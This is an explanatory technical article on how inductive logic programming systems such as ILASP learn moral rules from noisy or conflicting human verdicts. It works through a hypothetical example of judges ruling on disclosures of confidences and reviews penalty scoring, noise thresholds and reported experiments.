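# Noisy and conflicting moral judgments in logic-based rule learning

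## Learning rules from judged cases, and why conflicting judgments cause trouble

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a form of machine learning that produces logical rules. A person can read, dispute and correct these rules, whereas a neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that studies how computers might make or follow moral judgments, have used ILP to learn moral rules from judged cases. People say whether the conduct in each case was wrong, and the program looks for a short set of rules that gives the same verdicts.

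But people make mistakes when they judge cases, and even careful people disagree. Strict ILP can't handle either problem. A single pair of contradictory verdicts on the same case can leave the program with no answer, and how a designer should respond depends a good deal on why the verdicts conflict.

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, give several reasons for using ILP in machine ethics all the same. Judged moral cases are scarce, and ILP can generalise from a handful of them. People can inspect the rules it learns. Moral rules also tend to have exceptions, which the logic behind some ILP systems can express directly. However, when there are only five or ten verdicts to learn from, one bad verdict has a large effect on the learned rules.

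### What a learning task contains

*Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2022) describes the standard task, which has three inputs. The first is background knowledge, written B, which holds the facts and rules that the program may take as true. For moral cases, this is mostly a description of what happened. The second is a set of labelled examples. Positive examples, E⁺, are statements that should follow from the learned rules, and negative examples, E⁻, are statements that should not. The third is a hypothesis space, which contains every set of rules that the program may return. The user limits this space, which would otherwise be infinite, typically by declaring which terms may appear in a rule's conclusion and which in its conditions.

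A hypothesis, H, is one candidate set of rules from that space. It covers an example when it gives the result that the example's label requires. H covers a positive example e when e follows from H together with the background knowledge B (B ∪ H ⊨ e), and it covers a negative example e when e does not follow (B ∪ H ⊭ e). On the strict definition, H solves the task only if it covers every example. If several hypotheses do, many systems choose the shortest, counted in literals (the statements, plain or negated, that make up a rule).

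In *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019) built a small task of this sort about how customer service staff behave. The background knowledge listed five answers an employee might give a customer, along with whether each used a sensitive slogan such as "environmentally friendly" and whether it was relevant to the question. Three answers were labelled "unethical" and two "not unethical". The ILP system XHAIL learned in under two seconds that an answer is unethical if it uses a sensitive slogan and is not relevant. Either condition alone would have classified all five answers correctly, so the labels did not determine the rule on their own.

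### Negation as failure and answer sets

The word "not" in that learned rule has a special meaning, which comes from answer set programming (ASP), a rule language suited to reasoning with incomplete information. Here is an ASP rule about passing on something told in confidence:

```
wrong(X) :- disclosure(X), not consent(X).
```

The `X` stands for any case, the sign `:-` means "if", and the comma means "and". So a case is wrong if it is a disclosure and there is no consent. The condition `not consent(X)` holds whenever the program cannot prove that the person consented, even if there is no proof that the person refused. Logicians call this negation as failure. New facts can overturn a conclusion that depends on it. The program concludes `wrong(a)` if its only fact is `disclosure(a)`, but no longer does so once the fact `consent(a)` is added.

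An answer set is a consistent solution of an ASP program. *Logic-based Learning of Answer Set Programs*, a tutorial by Law, Russo and Broda, gives a test for whether a candidate set of statements is an answer set. The test deletes every rule that has a condition "not p" where p is in the candidate, then removes the "not" conditions from the remaining rules. The candidate is an answer set if it is the smallest set of statements that satisfies the resulting rules.

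For the disclosure rule and the single fact `disclosure(a)`, the candidate {disclosure(a), wrong(a)} passes the test. It does not contain consent, so the rule simplifies to "wrong(a) if disclosure(a)", and the smallest set that satisfies this rule and the fact is the candidate itself. The candidate {disclosure(a)} fails because the rule simplifies in the same way, so the smallest set must also include `wrong(a)`.

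This program has one answer set, but others have several or none. A program with the two rules "p if not q" and "q if not p" has two answer sets, {p} and {q}, because each statement holds exactly when the other is absent. A program that states a fact and also forbids it has no answer set.

### Twelve judges and three cases

Suppose twelve judges, five in group 1 and seven in group 2, consider three cases in which someone passes on what another person told them in confidence. Each judge gives one verdict per case, "wrong" or "not wrong".

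| Case | Consent given | Serious danger averted | Group 1 (5 judges) | Group 2 (7 judges) | All 12 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | 4 wrong, 1 not wrong | 7 wrong | 11 wrong, 1 not wrong |
| B | no | yes | 5 wrong | 7 not wrong | 5 wrong, 7 not wrong |
| C | yes | no | 5 not wrong | 7 not wrong | 12 not wrong |

As background knowledge, the three cases come to five facts:

```
disclosure(a).  disclosure(b).  disclosure(c).
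averts_danger(b).  consent(c).
```

Suppose every allowed rule concludes that a disclosure is wrong, and that consent and averted danger can each appear in its conditions plain, negated or not at all. This gives nine possible rules. A hypothesis is any subset of these rules, so there are 512 hypotheses. No rule uses `wrong` as a condition, so each of these programs has a single answer set.

Learning is easy when the verdicts agree. Given only group 2's verdicts, the learner would return the rule that a disclosure is wrong if it is made without consent and averts no danger. From the four members of group 1 who always agree with one another, it would return the shorter rule shown earlier, in which only consent matters.

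If the learner must cover all 36 verdicts, the task has no solution. On case A, a hypothesis that puts `wrong(a)` in the answer set fails to cover the lone "not wrong" verdict, and one that leaves it out fails to cover the other eleven. That one dissenting verdict is enough to make the task unsolvable. On case B, every hypothesis misses either the five verdicts of group 1 or the seven of group 2, so the best of the 512 hypotheses leaves six verdicts uncovered in total. When no hypothesis covers every example, one of the ILASP algorithms in the tutorial by Law and colleagues returns "UNSATISFIABLE" without a hypothesis.

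More elaborate rules about the cases would not help, but the argument rests on two assumptions. One is that the rules cannot mention the judge. If they could, the learner might cover every judgment by adding a special clause for the dissenter, though that clause would be useless for predicting a thirteenth judge's verdict.

The other assumption is that the program has one answer set. Law, Russo and Broda (2020) show what can happen without it in *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*. They gave ILASP, a system that learns ASP programs, two observations of three coins. One coin landed on tails the first time and on heads the second. ILASP covered both observations with a program that lets each coin fall either way, because a positive example requires only that at least one answer set match it. A program could likewise cover "wrong" and "not wrong" by permitting both.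 But this depends on how the user enters the verdicts. A negative example requires that no answer set match it, according to the ILASP manual's page *Partial Interpretations*. If the user enters "wrong" on case A as a positive example of `wrong(a)` and "not wrong" as a negative example of the same statement, the two examples contradict each other, however many answer sets the program has.

ILASP also requires strict coverage by default. Users can set a finite penalty for leaving an example uncovered, but an example with no stated penalty has an infinite one, as ILASP's *Noisy Examples* explains. The same manual page warns that when some labels are mistaken, covering every example may be neither possible nor desirable.

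### Five sources of conflict

The table does not show why people disagreed, and the right response to a conflict depends on its source. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on the quality of labelled data and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They conclude that problems which look the same in the labels often need different remedies. They cite a study of managers who treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of workers, although the instructions or the data were more likely at fault.

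The simplest source of conflict between moral verdicts is a slip. The dissenter on case A may have misread "without consent" as "with consent", or pressed the wrong button. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) reserves the word "error" for labels given for an invalid reason, such as an accident or a misunderstood instruction. By that definition, being outvoted eleven to one may be grounds for suspecting an error, but it doesn't prove one.

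The dissenter may also have changed their mind, and might have said "wrong" a week earlier. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated the same six comparisons in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated comparison changed about 6 to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the comparison involved harder trade-offs. Some of these changes may have come from reflection and others from tiredness or inattention. A learner should take the reflective changes into account and ignore the rest, but it cannot tell them apart using the answers alone. With one verdict per judge per case, as in the table, it cannot even detect a change.

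Case B looks more like lasting disagreement. All five judges in group 1 hold that averting danger does not excuse the disclosure, and all seven in group 2 hold that it does, which could happen without anyone misreading the case. The amount of lasting disagreement varies with the material, and a raw count of conflicting answers can exaggerate it. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic online comments, annotators gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and marked the answers that differed without contradicting each other, agreement was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, meaning that the annotators read a comment differently but accepted the other reading as valid. Vague instructions can produce a similar pattern. If nobody has told the judges whether "wrong" means immoral or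 against professional rules, the two groups may be answering different questions.

Sometimes the description of a case leaves out something that matters. If the table had no column on averted danger, cases A and B would be indistinguishable, because both are disclosures without consent. The learner would then get 16 verdicts of "wrong" and 8 of "not wrong" for the same description, and all seven judges in group 2 would appear to contradict themselves, although each applied a clear principle. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives a real-world example. Whether a text containing a reclaimed slur is hate speech depends on who wrote it, so a label based on the text alone is partly a guess. Cropper and Dumančić count missing relations in the background knowledge as a kind of noise distinct from wrong labels, and call the handling of imperfect background knowledge an under-explored topic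 in ILP. Even with the column on averted danger, the description of case B could be missing a feature. Perhaps group 1 assumed that the speaker could have given a warning without naming anyone, and group 2 assumed the opposite.

Norms also change over time. If group 1 had judged the cases twenty years ago and group 2 last month, the split on case B might reflect a shift in what people expect of someone who keeps a secret. Such a shift can happen without any judge changing their mind, as new judges replace old ones. Both sets of verdicts can then be accurate for their own date, and a learner that pools them may return a rule that fits neither period. Law and colleagues note that changing circumstances can require regular revision of an ASP program. Revising moral rules for this reason requires recording when each judge gave each verdict.

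A designer who has some idea why the verdicts conflict can choose among four treatments. The learner can treat some of the conflicting verdicts as errors and accept a penalty for a hypothesis that does not cover them. It can treat the conflict as a difference between groups of judges and learn separate rules for each group. It can treat the conflict as a sign that a general rule has an exception, for example that disclosure without consent is wrong unless it prevents serious danger. Or it can keep the conflict in its output and, for case B, return both verdicts, no verdict, or a number showing how the judges split.

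## Treating conflicting verdicts as errors: penalties and scores in ILASP

A learner that treats conflicting verdicts as errors looks for a short rule that agrees with most of them and allows the rule to contradict the rest. Law, Russo and Broda (2018) argue for this approach in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples* by analogy with how people learn. Someone who has noticed a general pattern can disregard an observation that does not fit it, and a program meant to learn as people do needs the same ability.

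There is also a statistical argument against covering every example. In their 2020 description of ILASP, Law and colleagues warn that a program that does so may be overfitting, meaning that it reproduces accidents of the data along with the pattern. On this view, the lone "not wrong" verdict on case A probably reflects something about the judge rather than the case, so the learner should leave it uncovered unless a very small change to the rules would cover it.

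In practice, "noise" covers more than slips. In one experiment, Law and colleagues learned the preferences of 60 people who had each compared every pair among ten cars. Some people had given circular answers, preferring one car to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, so no ranking rule could cover all their answers. In another experiment, each participant had ranked ten kinds of sushi consistently. Law and colleagues still allowed for noise, because a participant might have cared about something the data did not record. In both experiments they learned each person's preferences separately, so a difference between two people never counted as noise. Pooling the verdicts of twelve judges means that disagreements between the judges can count as noise too.

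### How ILASP represents a verdict

ILASP reads examples in a format called a weighted context-dependent partial interpretation, which *Bridging Logic Programming and Deep Learning for Explainability through ILASP* (2025) still uses. Here is one "wrong" verdict on case B:

```
#pos(b1@1, {wrong}, {}, {averts_danger.}).
```

`b1` names the example, and `@1` sets its penalty to 1. The first pair of braces lists the atoms (simple statements) that the example requires, and the second lists those it forbids. The last pair holds the context, a small program that applies only to this example and here states the facts of the case. A positive example needs only one answer set that contains all the required atoms and none of the forbidden ones.

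For a "not wrong" verdict, `wrong` goes in the second pair of braces instead. Law and colleagues encoded negative labels this way when they compared ILASP with a neural learner, after ensuring that each program had only one answer set. The encoding is safe under that condition because if the only answer set lacks `wrong`, no answer set contains it.

Since each example brings its own context, the rules no longer need the variable `X` to say which case they are about. All three cases are disclosures, so the rules can also drop that condition. The two rules that matter most then become:

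```
wrong :- not consent.
wrong :- not consent, not averts_danger.
```

The shorter one will be the "consent rule" from here on, and the longer one the "two-condition rule".

### The score

ILASP looks for the hypothesis H with the lowest score on the task T, where

S(H, T) = |H| + pen(H, T).

|H| is the length of the hypothesis in literals, including each rule's conclusion. The consent rule has length 2 and the two-condition rule has length 3. The term pen(H, T) is the sum of the penalties of all the examples that H leaves uncovered.

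An infinite penalty makes an example compulsory, because any hypothesis that fails to cover it has an infinite score, and Law and colleagues accept only hypotheses with finite scores as solutions. A designer could use an infinite penalty for a verdict that no number of dissenters should overturn. If all the penalties are finite, every hypothesis, including the empty one, is a solution, though some are better than others, so contradictory verdicts no longer make the task unsolvable.

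When several judges give the same verdict on the same case, each verdict is a separate example with its own identifier. A hypothesis that leaves all of them uncovered pays for each one, so votes add up. Seven identical examples with penalty 1 have the same effect as one example with penalty 7, and the 36 verdicts of the running example fit into five lines:

```
#pos(a_wrong@11,     {wrong}, {},      {}).
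#pos(a_not_wrong@1,  {},      {wrong}, {}).
#pos(b_wrong@5,      {wrong}, {},      {averts_danger.}).
#pos(b_not_wrong@7,  {},      {wrong}, {averts_danger.}).
#pos(c_not_wrong@12, {},      {wrong}, {consent.}).
```

These are the scores of the three hypotheses worth considering:

| Hypothesis | Length | Uncovered verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty (nothing is wrong) | 0 | 11 on A, 5 on B | 16 |
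| `wrong :- not consent.` | 2 | 1 on A, 7 on B | 10 |
| `wrong :- not consent, not averts_danger.` | 3 | 1 on A, 5 on B | 9 |

The other 509 hypotheses all score at least 12, so ILASP returns the two-condition rule. Its extra condition adds one literal and removes two penalties. A condition is worth adding whenever it reduces the total penalty by more than it increases the rule's length.

The winning rule is group 2's principle, so the five judges in group 1 who called the disclosure in case B wrong are treated as mistaken, like the lone dissenter on case A, although nobody has found a fault in their reasoning. The five lines of input do not record who gave which verdict, so ILASP cannot detect that the five dissenters on case B all belong to the same group.

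A single changed vote could also reverse the result. If one of the seven judges in group 2 had said "wrong" on case B, the vote would have been six to six. Both rules would then leave seven verdicts uncovered, and the consent rule would win with the lower score, 9 to 10, because it is shorter. Breaking a confidence to avert serious danger would then be wrong instead of permissible.

Only the margin between the two verdicts on each case affects the outcome. Every hypothesis here covers exactly one of the two verdicts on a case, so deleting one "wrong" and one "not wrong" from the same case lowers every hypothesis's score by 1 and leaves their order unchanged. Repeating this until no case has opposing verdicts leaves ten "wrong" on A, two "not wrong" on B and twelve "not wrong" on C. The hypotheses then score 10, 4 and 3. A split of seven to five or 107 to 105 has the same effect as two judges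 who agree.

### Setting the penalties

Law and colleagues gave all examples the same penalty in most of their tasks. With a penalty of 1, leaving one verdict uncovered adds as much to the score as adding one literal, so when there are few verdicts, a rule can add more to the score than the penalties it avoids. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a task of two examples. A rule with two literals covers both and scores 2, but the empty hypothesis leaves only one uncovered and scores 1, so the best answer is to learn nothing.

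The same would happen with a single judge from group 2. The two-condition rule covers all three of that judge's verdicts and scores 3, while the empty hypothesis misses only the "wrong" verdict on case A and scores 1. ILASP would return no rules, so no case would be classed as wrong. The two-condition rule has the lower score only when there are at least four such judges.

Multiplying every penalty by a constant w makes coverage matter more than length. Law and colleagues used w = 100 in their comparison with the neural learner so that coverage would matter far more. With penalties of 100, one judge from group 2 is enough to establish the two-condition rule.

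But so high a penalty can also turn one slip into a rule. Suppose a single judge considers a fourth case, in which the person consented and the disclosure averted a danger, and presses "wrong" by accident. With penalties of 1, the two-condition rule leaves this verdict uncovered and still wins. With penalties of 100, it pays to add a second rule:

```
wrong :- consent, averts_danger.
```

The rule adds three literals and avoids 100 points in penalties. ILASP's hypothesis would now classify a disclosure as wrong if the person agreed to it and it prevented harm.

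Designers can also adjust the weight given to a rule's length, as Parac and colleagues do. In the running example, if each literal added 3 points instead of 1, the system would select the consent rule, with 14 points, over the two-condition rule, with 15, and the empty hypothesis, with 16. At 5 points per literal, it would select the empty hypothesis. The same 36 verdicts can therefore yield any of three moral positions, depending on a setting unrelated to morality. ILASP's formula is fixed, but Law and colleagues mention a newer system that lets users define their own scoring function.

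Unequal penalties can compensate for rare labels. In one task, Law and colleagues used video data to learn when two people start or stop meeting. Of 24,530 pairs of consecutive moments, only 22 showed a change in who was meeting. They gave each of those 22 examples a penalty of 100, because with equal penalties ILASP would probably have treated them as noise and returned the empty hypothesis. Serious wrongs could be just as rare in a record of ordinary conduct.

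A more systematic method makes each label's penalty proportional to the share of examples with the *other* label. For two labels, Law and colleagues used

penalty of a positive example = w × |E⁻| / (|E⁺| + |E⁻|),

and the mirror image for negative examples. Missing a tenth of the positive examples then costs the same as missing a tenth of the negative ones. The running example has 16 "wrong" verdicts and 20 "not wrong" verdicts. With w = 100, the penalties round to 56 for "wrong" and 44 for "not wrong", and the two-condition rule still wins, by 327 to 354.

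However, balancing also lets uncontroversial cases decide a controversial one. Suppose the designer adds one more easy case, another disclosure with consent, and all twelve judges say "not wrong". The penalties become 67 for "wrong" and 33 for "not wrong". The consent rule now wins with the lower score, 266 to 371, even though no judge has changed their mind about case B and the new case has no bearing on it. Balancing makes sense when a label is rare because of how the data were collected.

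### Penalties from a confidence estimate

A penalty can also express how far to trust an example. Cunnington, Law and colleagues (2021), in *FFNSL*, combine a neural network that interprets images with a system such as ILASP that learns rules from the results. One of their tasks is a card game in which each of four players plays a card, and the highest card in the first player's suit wins. The network identifies each card and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. The penalty for the whole example is

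⌊100 × lowest confidence⌋ + 1,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If the four confidences are 0.95, 0.92, 0.80 and 0.94, the penalty is 81. The description of the round depends on all four cards, so the formula makes the example only as reliable as its least certain card.

Whether such penalties help depends on the quality of the confidence estimates. Cunnington and colleagues tested two networks on decks with unfamiliar designs. On one deck, a standard network identified only 7% of the cards correctly, yet 96% of its answers had a confidence of at least 0.95. A network designed to express uncertainty was similarly inaccurate, but only 10% of its answers had confidence that high. Cunnington and colleagues then compared penalties based on confidence with a constant penalty of 10 for every example. With the standard network, the confidence-based penalties did not help. With the second network,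 they clearly helped only when the change in the images was most severe.

In FFNSL the network is already trained when rule learning starts. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Answer Set Programs from Raw Data* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2022) introduces NSIL, which trains the network and learns the rules together, updating the penalties after every round. In one task the system receives two handwritten digits and their sum, but not the digits' values or the fact that the label is a sum. For each combination of digits and label, NSIL keeps two examples, one that requires the label and one that forbids it. The network's confidence in a combination raises the penalty of the requiring example and lowers that of the forbidding one. If the system often fails to predict a label correctly, NSIL raises the penalties of the forbidding examples for the combinations that the current rules connect with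 that label.

Cunnington and colleagues describe a case in which the current rules are wrong and the system predicts the label 3 correctly only 5% of the time. The rules connect three combinations with this label: 0 and 4, 1 and 2, and 2 and 3. For images with this label, the network predicts 1 and 2 with 75% confidence, so the example requiring "1 and 2 give 3" gets a weight of 75 and its opposite gets 0. The examples that forbid the label for the two false combinations get about 32 each, which is the 95% error rate divided among the three combinations. NSIL adds 1 to every weight because ILASP accepts only positive integers. In the next round, these penalties push the learner away from the faulty rules.

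NSIL's opposed examples resemble the verdicts on case B, where five votes require `wrong` and seven forbid it. But NSIL can rely on the sums being correct, so wrong predictions reveal bad rules. Twelve disagreeing judges provide no such check, so a learner that reduced the penalties of verdicts that contradicted its current rule could confirm whichever rule it found first.

Parac and colleagues convert uncertainty into something like votes. Their program learns the stages of a task from unreliable sensors. In one example, a sensor for coffee machines is right 99% of the time, whether or not a machine is present. But coffee machines are so rare on the map that when the sensor reports one, the probability that it is there is only 65%. The program generates many possible versions of what happened, and a coffee machine appears at that point in about 65% of them. It then merges identical versions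 into one example, with a penalty proportional to their number.

Parac and colleagues point out a drawback of this method. An infrequent example may be noise or may be rare but valid, and a low penalty makes the learner more likely to ignore it in either case. They address this by generating extra examples from what the program has learned before. A moral learner that takes its penalties from vote counts would face the same risk with unusual cases that only a few judges have seen.

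### Vote shares and stated confidence as penalties

A designer might prefer to set penalties by vote share so that cases with many judges do not dominate. On a scale of 100, the verdicts on case B would have penalties of 42 for "wrong" and 58 for "not wrong". This does not change the winner in the running example, where every case has twelve judges, but it matters when panels vary in size. Vote shares measure how divided the judges are, not how likely the majority is to be right, so a two-to-one vote among three judges would carry the same weight as a vote of 200 to 100, though the larger vote is far stronger evidence about what most people think.

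Probability theory offers one way to give penalties a meaning. In 1997 McCreath and Sharma, in *ILP with Noise and Fixed Example Size*, derived a method for finding the most probable hypothesis given noisy examples. It evaluates a hypothesis as a whole, whereas many systems at the time built theirs greedily, one clause at a time. A simple calculation in the same spirit applies to the running example. Assume that each extra literal halves a hypothesis's initial probability, and that each verdict is mistaken with the same probability ε, independently of the others. The most probable hypothesis is then the one that minimises

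|H| + log₂((1 − ε)/ε) × (number of uncovered verdicts).

The logarithm is the penalty. It is 1 if judges are wrong one time in three, about 3.2 if they are wrong one time in ten, and 0 if they are wrong half the time. Under these assumptions, the penalty of 1 in the running example implies that the judges are fairly unreliable.

The same formula could turn a judge's stated confidence into a penalty. A judge who is 90% sure would get about 3.2, more than five times the 0.6 for one who is 60% sure. The FFNSL formula would give them 91 and 61. It would also give 51 to a judge who is 50% sure, which is only a guess when there are two possible verdicts. The formula is reasonable in FFNSL because the network chooses among 52 cards, so 50% confidence in one of them is informative.

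A judge's confidence is harder to interpret than the confidence in FFNSL, which concerns the *description* of an example (which cards the players laid down), with the label taken as given. A judge who reports being 95% sure may mean that the danger in case B was almost certainly real, that the principle about keeping secrets is almost certainly correct, or simply that they feel strongly. Suppose the judges in group 1 all say 95% and those in group 2 all say 60%. Under the FFNSL formula, the five "wrong" verdicts on case B have a combined penalty of 480 and the seven "not wrong" verdicts have 427, so the consent rule now wins. That may be a good outcome if group 1 knew more about the facts, but if its members merely have stronger convictions, their verdicts count for more only because they are surer of themselves.

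The probabilistic reading also shows that the error view assumes there is a correct verdict and that judges make mistakes independently. If the judges in group 1 all learned the same principle from the same teacher, their five verdicts are closer to one piece of evidence than to five, but the score still adds them up.

### Noise thresholds

Some other ILP systems limit how many examples a hypothesis may leave uncovered, and accept any hypothesis within that limit. HYPER/N, which Oblak and Bratko introduced in 2010, requires the user to state the proportion of noise in advance. Law and colleagues acknowledge that a limit makes the search easier, since the system can stop at the first acceptable hypothesis, but they object that the user has to guess the limit. If it is too low, the task may have no solution or the result may overfit. If it is too high, the system may accept a poor hypothesis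 when a better one exists.

The running example shows both problems. The best hypothesis misses 6 of the 36 verdicts, or about 17%. With a 10% limit, no hypothesis qualifies. With a 25% limit, both the consent rule (8 misses) and the two-condition rule (6 misses) qualify, so the answer on case B may depend on which one the system tries first. With a 50% limit, the empty hypothesis also qualifies, since it misses 16.

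Minimising a score avoids this guess, and Law and colleagues count it as an advantage of ILASP that users do not have to specify the noise level. They report accuracy above 90% on one synthetic task even with a fifth of the labels wrong. The user must still choose penalties, which means deciding how much weight to give to covering examples relative to keeping the hypothesis short. In the probabilistic reading, that choice amounts to an estimate of how often judges are mistaken. Parac and colleagues treat the sum of all penalties as a "penalty budget" that the user can raise to make the learner cover more examples. The advantage of a score is that a poor estimate still yields the best hypothesis according to that estimate, whereas a badly chosen limit may yield an arbitrary hypothesis or none.

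### How ILASP finds the lowest score

With 512 hypotheses, a computer could simply check them all. Realistic tasks have far too many for that. ILASP3, released in 2017, and its successor ILASP4 instead convert examples into constraints on which rules a hypothesis may contain. Law (2021), in *Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming*, describes the method as a loop with four steps:

1. Find the hypothesis with the lowest score according to the constraints collected so far.
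2. Look for an example that this hypothesis leaves uncovered and has not yet paid for. If there is none, return the hypothesis.
3. Work out a constraint that explains the failure, such as "to cover this example, a hypothesis must contain at least one of these four rules".
4. Check whether the same constraint applies to other examples, and attach it to them too.

In the running example, a hypothesis covers a "wrong" verdict on case A only if it contains at least one of the four rules that apply to a disclosure without consent or averted danger. These are `wrong` with no conditions, the consent rule, the two-condition rule, and the rule that a disclosure is wrong if it averts no danger. To cover the "not wrong" verdict on A, a hypothesis must contain none of the four. Here is one way the search could go:

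| Round | Best hypothesis so far | Provisional score | Uncovered verdict found | Verdicts that get the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty | 0 | "wrong" on A | 11 |
| 2 | `wrong.` | 1 | "not wrong" on C | 12 |
| 3 | `wrong :- not consent.` | 2 | "not wrong" on B | 7 |
| 4 | `wrong :- not consent, not averts_danger.` | 3 | "wrong" on B | 5 |
| 5 | The same | 8 | "not wrong" on A | 1 |
| 6 | The same | 9 | None | |

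A provisional score is never too high, because it can only leave out the penalties of failures the search has not found yet. When no such failures remain, the score is exact, and no other hypothesis can score lower. Law proves that, given enough time and memory, the loop ends with a lowest-scoring hypothesis if the task has a solution. Law and colleagues note that the hypothesis with the lowest score on the training examples will not necessarily do best on new ones.

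The fourth step matters most when examples are noisy. Without it, the first round would add a penalty of only 1 to the empty hypothesis, and the search might have to find the same failure many times before learning a rule became worthwhile. An earlier version, ILASP2i, which collected uncovered examples one at a time, had this weakness. Law tested the versions on learning what makes a graph Hamiltonian, which means that a route can visit every point once and return to the start. With 60 examples, 5% of them mislabelled, ILASP2i took 237 seconds, ILASP3 took 36, and the two variants of ILASP4 took 6 and 9. With 120 examples, ILASP2i did not finish within half an hour, while the others took 22 to 68 seconds.

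ILASP4 differs from ILASP3 in the third step. ILASP3 computes a complete constraint, which a hypothesis satisfies if and only if it covers the example. These constraints can become extremely long when programs have many answer sets. ILASP4 computes shorter constraints that every covering hypothesis must satisfy but that some other hypotheses satisfy too. It may therefore have to process the same example several times, but each round is usually much quicker. In one noise-free task that required the learner to invent a new concept, ILASP3 took 1,092 seconds and ILASP4 took 12 to 15. When each program has a single answer set, as in the running example, Law expects them to perform about equally well.

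Law and colleagues prove that, for tasks without variables, finite penalties do not move ILASP's basic decision problems into a harder complexity class. Complexity classes group problems by how the effort of solving them grows with their size. Checking whether a given hypothesis is a solution is DP-complete, with or without noise. Roughly, this means that it combines finding an answer set that matches a positive example with proving that no answer set matches a negative one. Deciding whether a task has any solution is Σ₂ᴾ-complete in both settings, and this class is generally thought to be harder than DP.

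This is partly because a hypothesis counts as a solution if its score is finite, which depends only on the examples with infinite penalties. Examples with finite penalties therefore do not affect the answer to either question. They matter when ILASP searches for the *best* solution, a problem that the theorem does not address. In Law and colleagues' experiments, that search took longer as the share of wrong labels rose.

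## How well noise-tolerant learners recover rules from wrong labels

ILASP returns the hypothesis with the lowest score, but that hypothesis may still be wrong. Researchers usually test a learner by starting from a known rule, generating correctly labelled examples, making some of the labels wrong and checking whether the learner recovers the rule. Law and colleagues ran such tests on ILASP3 in 2018 and also compared it with other systems on less artificial data.

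### Graphs and journeys with flipped labels

In the first test, ILASP3 had to learn what makes a graph Hamiltonian. Law and colleagues generated between 20 and 200 random graphs with one to four points each, half of them Hamiltonian. They mislabeled a random 5%, 10% or 20% of the graphs. They repeated each experiment 50 times and checked the learned hypotheses on 1,000 new graphs.

ILASP3's average accuracy was well over 90% even when 20% of the labels were wrong, although it needed more graphs to reach that level as the noise increased. With only a few graphs, ignoring a correct label or adding a rule to fit a wrong one adds only a small penalty. With many graphs, a hypothesis that ignores one correct label will probably miss others like it, and the penalties add up. Random mistakes share no such pattern, so no short rule can cover many of them.

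The second test concerned preferences between journeys. The hypotheses consisted of weak constraints, which are ASP rules that rank answer sets by preference without excluding any. One might favour journeys with less walking, and another, with lower priority, might favour cheaper ones. Law and colleagues chose one to three weak constraints as the hidden preferences and generated up to 200 comparisons of two journeys. One journey was better in half of the comparisons, and the two were equally good in the rest. A wrong label reversed the preference or marked equally good journeys as unequal.

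Accuracy was again above 90% with 20% of the labels wrong, not much different from the result with 5%. It could have stayed this high because nearly every hypothesis in the hypothesis space was accurate, in which case a learner would do well whatever the labels were. To check this, Law and colleagues raised the noise to 40%, using up to 100 comparisons, and accuracy fell to just under 80%. The labels therefore did affect the result, and ILASP3 could still learn a good deal from very poor ones.

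### Video and text labelled by people

The video task described earlier, about when two people start or stop meeting, comes from the CAVIAR dataset, in which people labelled the meetings by hand. Law and colleagues compared ILASP3 with OLED, a system that revises its rules as it works through the examples and does not guarantee the lowest score. The 22 moments of change had a penalty of 100, which kept ILASP3 from treating them as noise.

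| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILASP3 | 0.832 | 0.853 | 0.842 | 576 seconds |
| OLED | 0.678 | 0.953 | 0.792 | 107 seconds |

Precision is the share of a system's positive answers that are right, recall is the share of actual positives it finds, and F1 combines the two. OLED missed fewer positives than ILASP3 but produced more false positives. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Law and colleagues gave ILASP3 some common-sense restrictions on its rules, for instance that a meeting can end only if it is already happening.

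They also compared ILASP3 with a system called Inspire on chunking, the task of splitting sentences into short phrases. Both systems used the same scoring formula, but Inspire finds an approximate solution. ILASP3 had the higher F1 in all ten comparisons, by 1.1 to 5.5 percentage points with 100 examples and by 3.8 to 9.3 with 500. On four of the five datasets, Inspire did worse with 500 examples than with 100, possibly because the larger search left it further from the best hypothesis.

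These two experiments are good evidence for searching until the lowest score is certain. They are weaker evidence about learning from wrong labels, because nobody knew which labels were wrong. The researchers also tested each hypothesis against labels from the same source, so correctly rejecting a human mistake would have counted as an error.

### When most of the labels are wrong

Law and colleagues compared ILASP with δILP, a neural learner that Evans and Grefenstette introduced in 2018. δILP learns rules by gradual numerical adjustment, the way a neural network is trained. Evans and Grefenstette had written that existing ILP approaches could not learn the intended rule if any examples were mislabelled. To refute this, Law and colleagues ran ILASP3 on five of their six test problems, with 0% to 90% of the examples mislabelled.

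With up to 40% of the labels wrong, ILASP3 and δILP had similar error rates on most of the problems. Beyond 50%, ILASP3's error came close to 100% on some problems, while δILP's stayed much lower. On the "member" problem, which tests whether an item belongs to a list, δILP's error was below 20% even with 90% of the labels wrong.

Law and colleagues argue that ILASP3 behaved correctly. Once more than half the labels are wrong, the data support the opposite of the intended rule, so the learner should return that opposite. On the "less than" problem, ILASP3 learned "greater than or equal to". By their argument, an ideal learner has almost no error until about half the labels are wrong and almost 100% error after that. Law and colleagues suspect that δILP did better at 90% noise because it could not express the opposite rule. The opposite of "member" needs negation as failure, which δILP lacks.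 But the opposite of "less than" can be written without it, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

The running example shows how the reversal would look with moral verdicts. Suppose that group 2's principle is correct, every penalty is 1, and the same number of the twelve judges are mistaken about each case. ILASP would then return the following:

| Judges mistaken on each case | Hypothesis with the lowest score | In words |
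|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | `wrong :- not consent, not averts_danger.` | The correct rule |
| 5 or 6 | Empty | Nothing is wrong |
| 7 | `wrong.` | Every disclosure is wrong |
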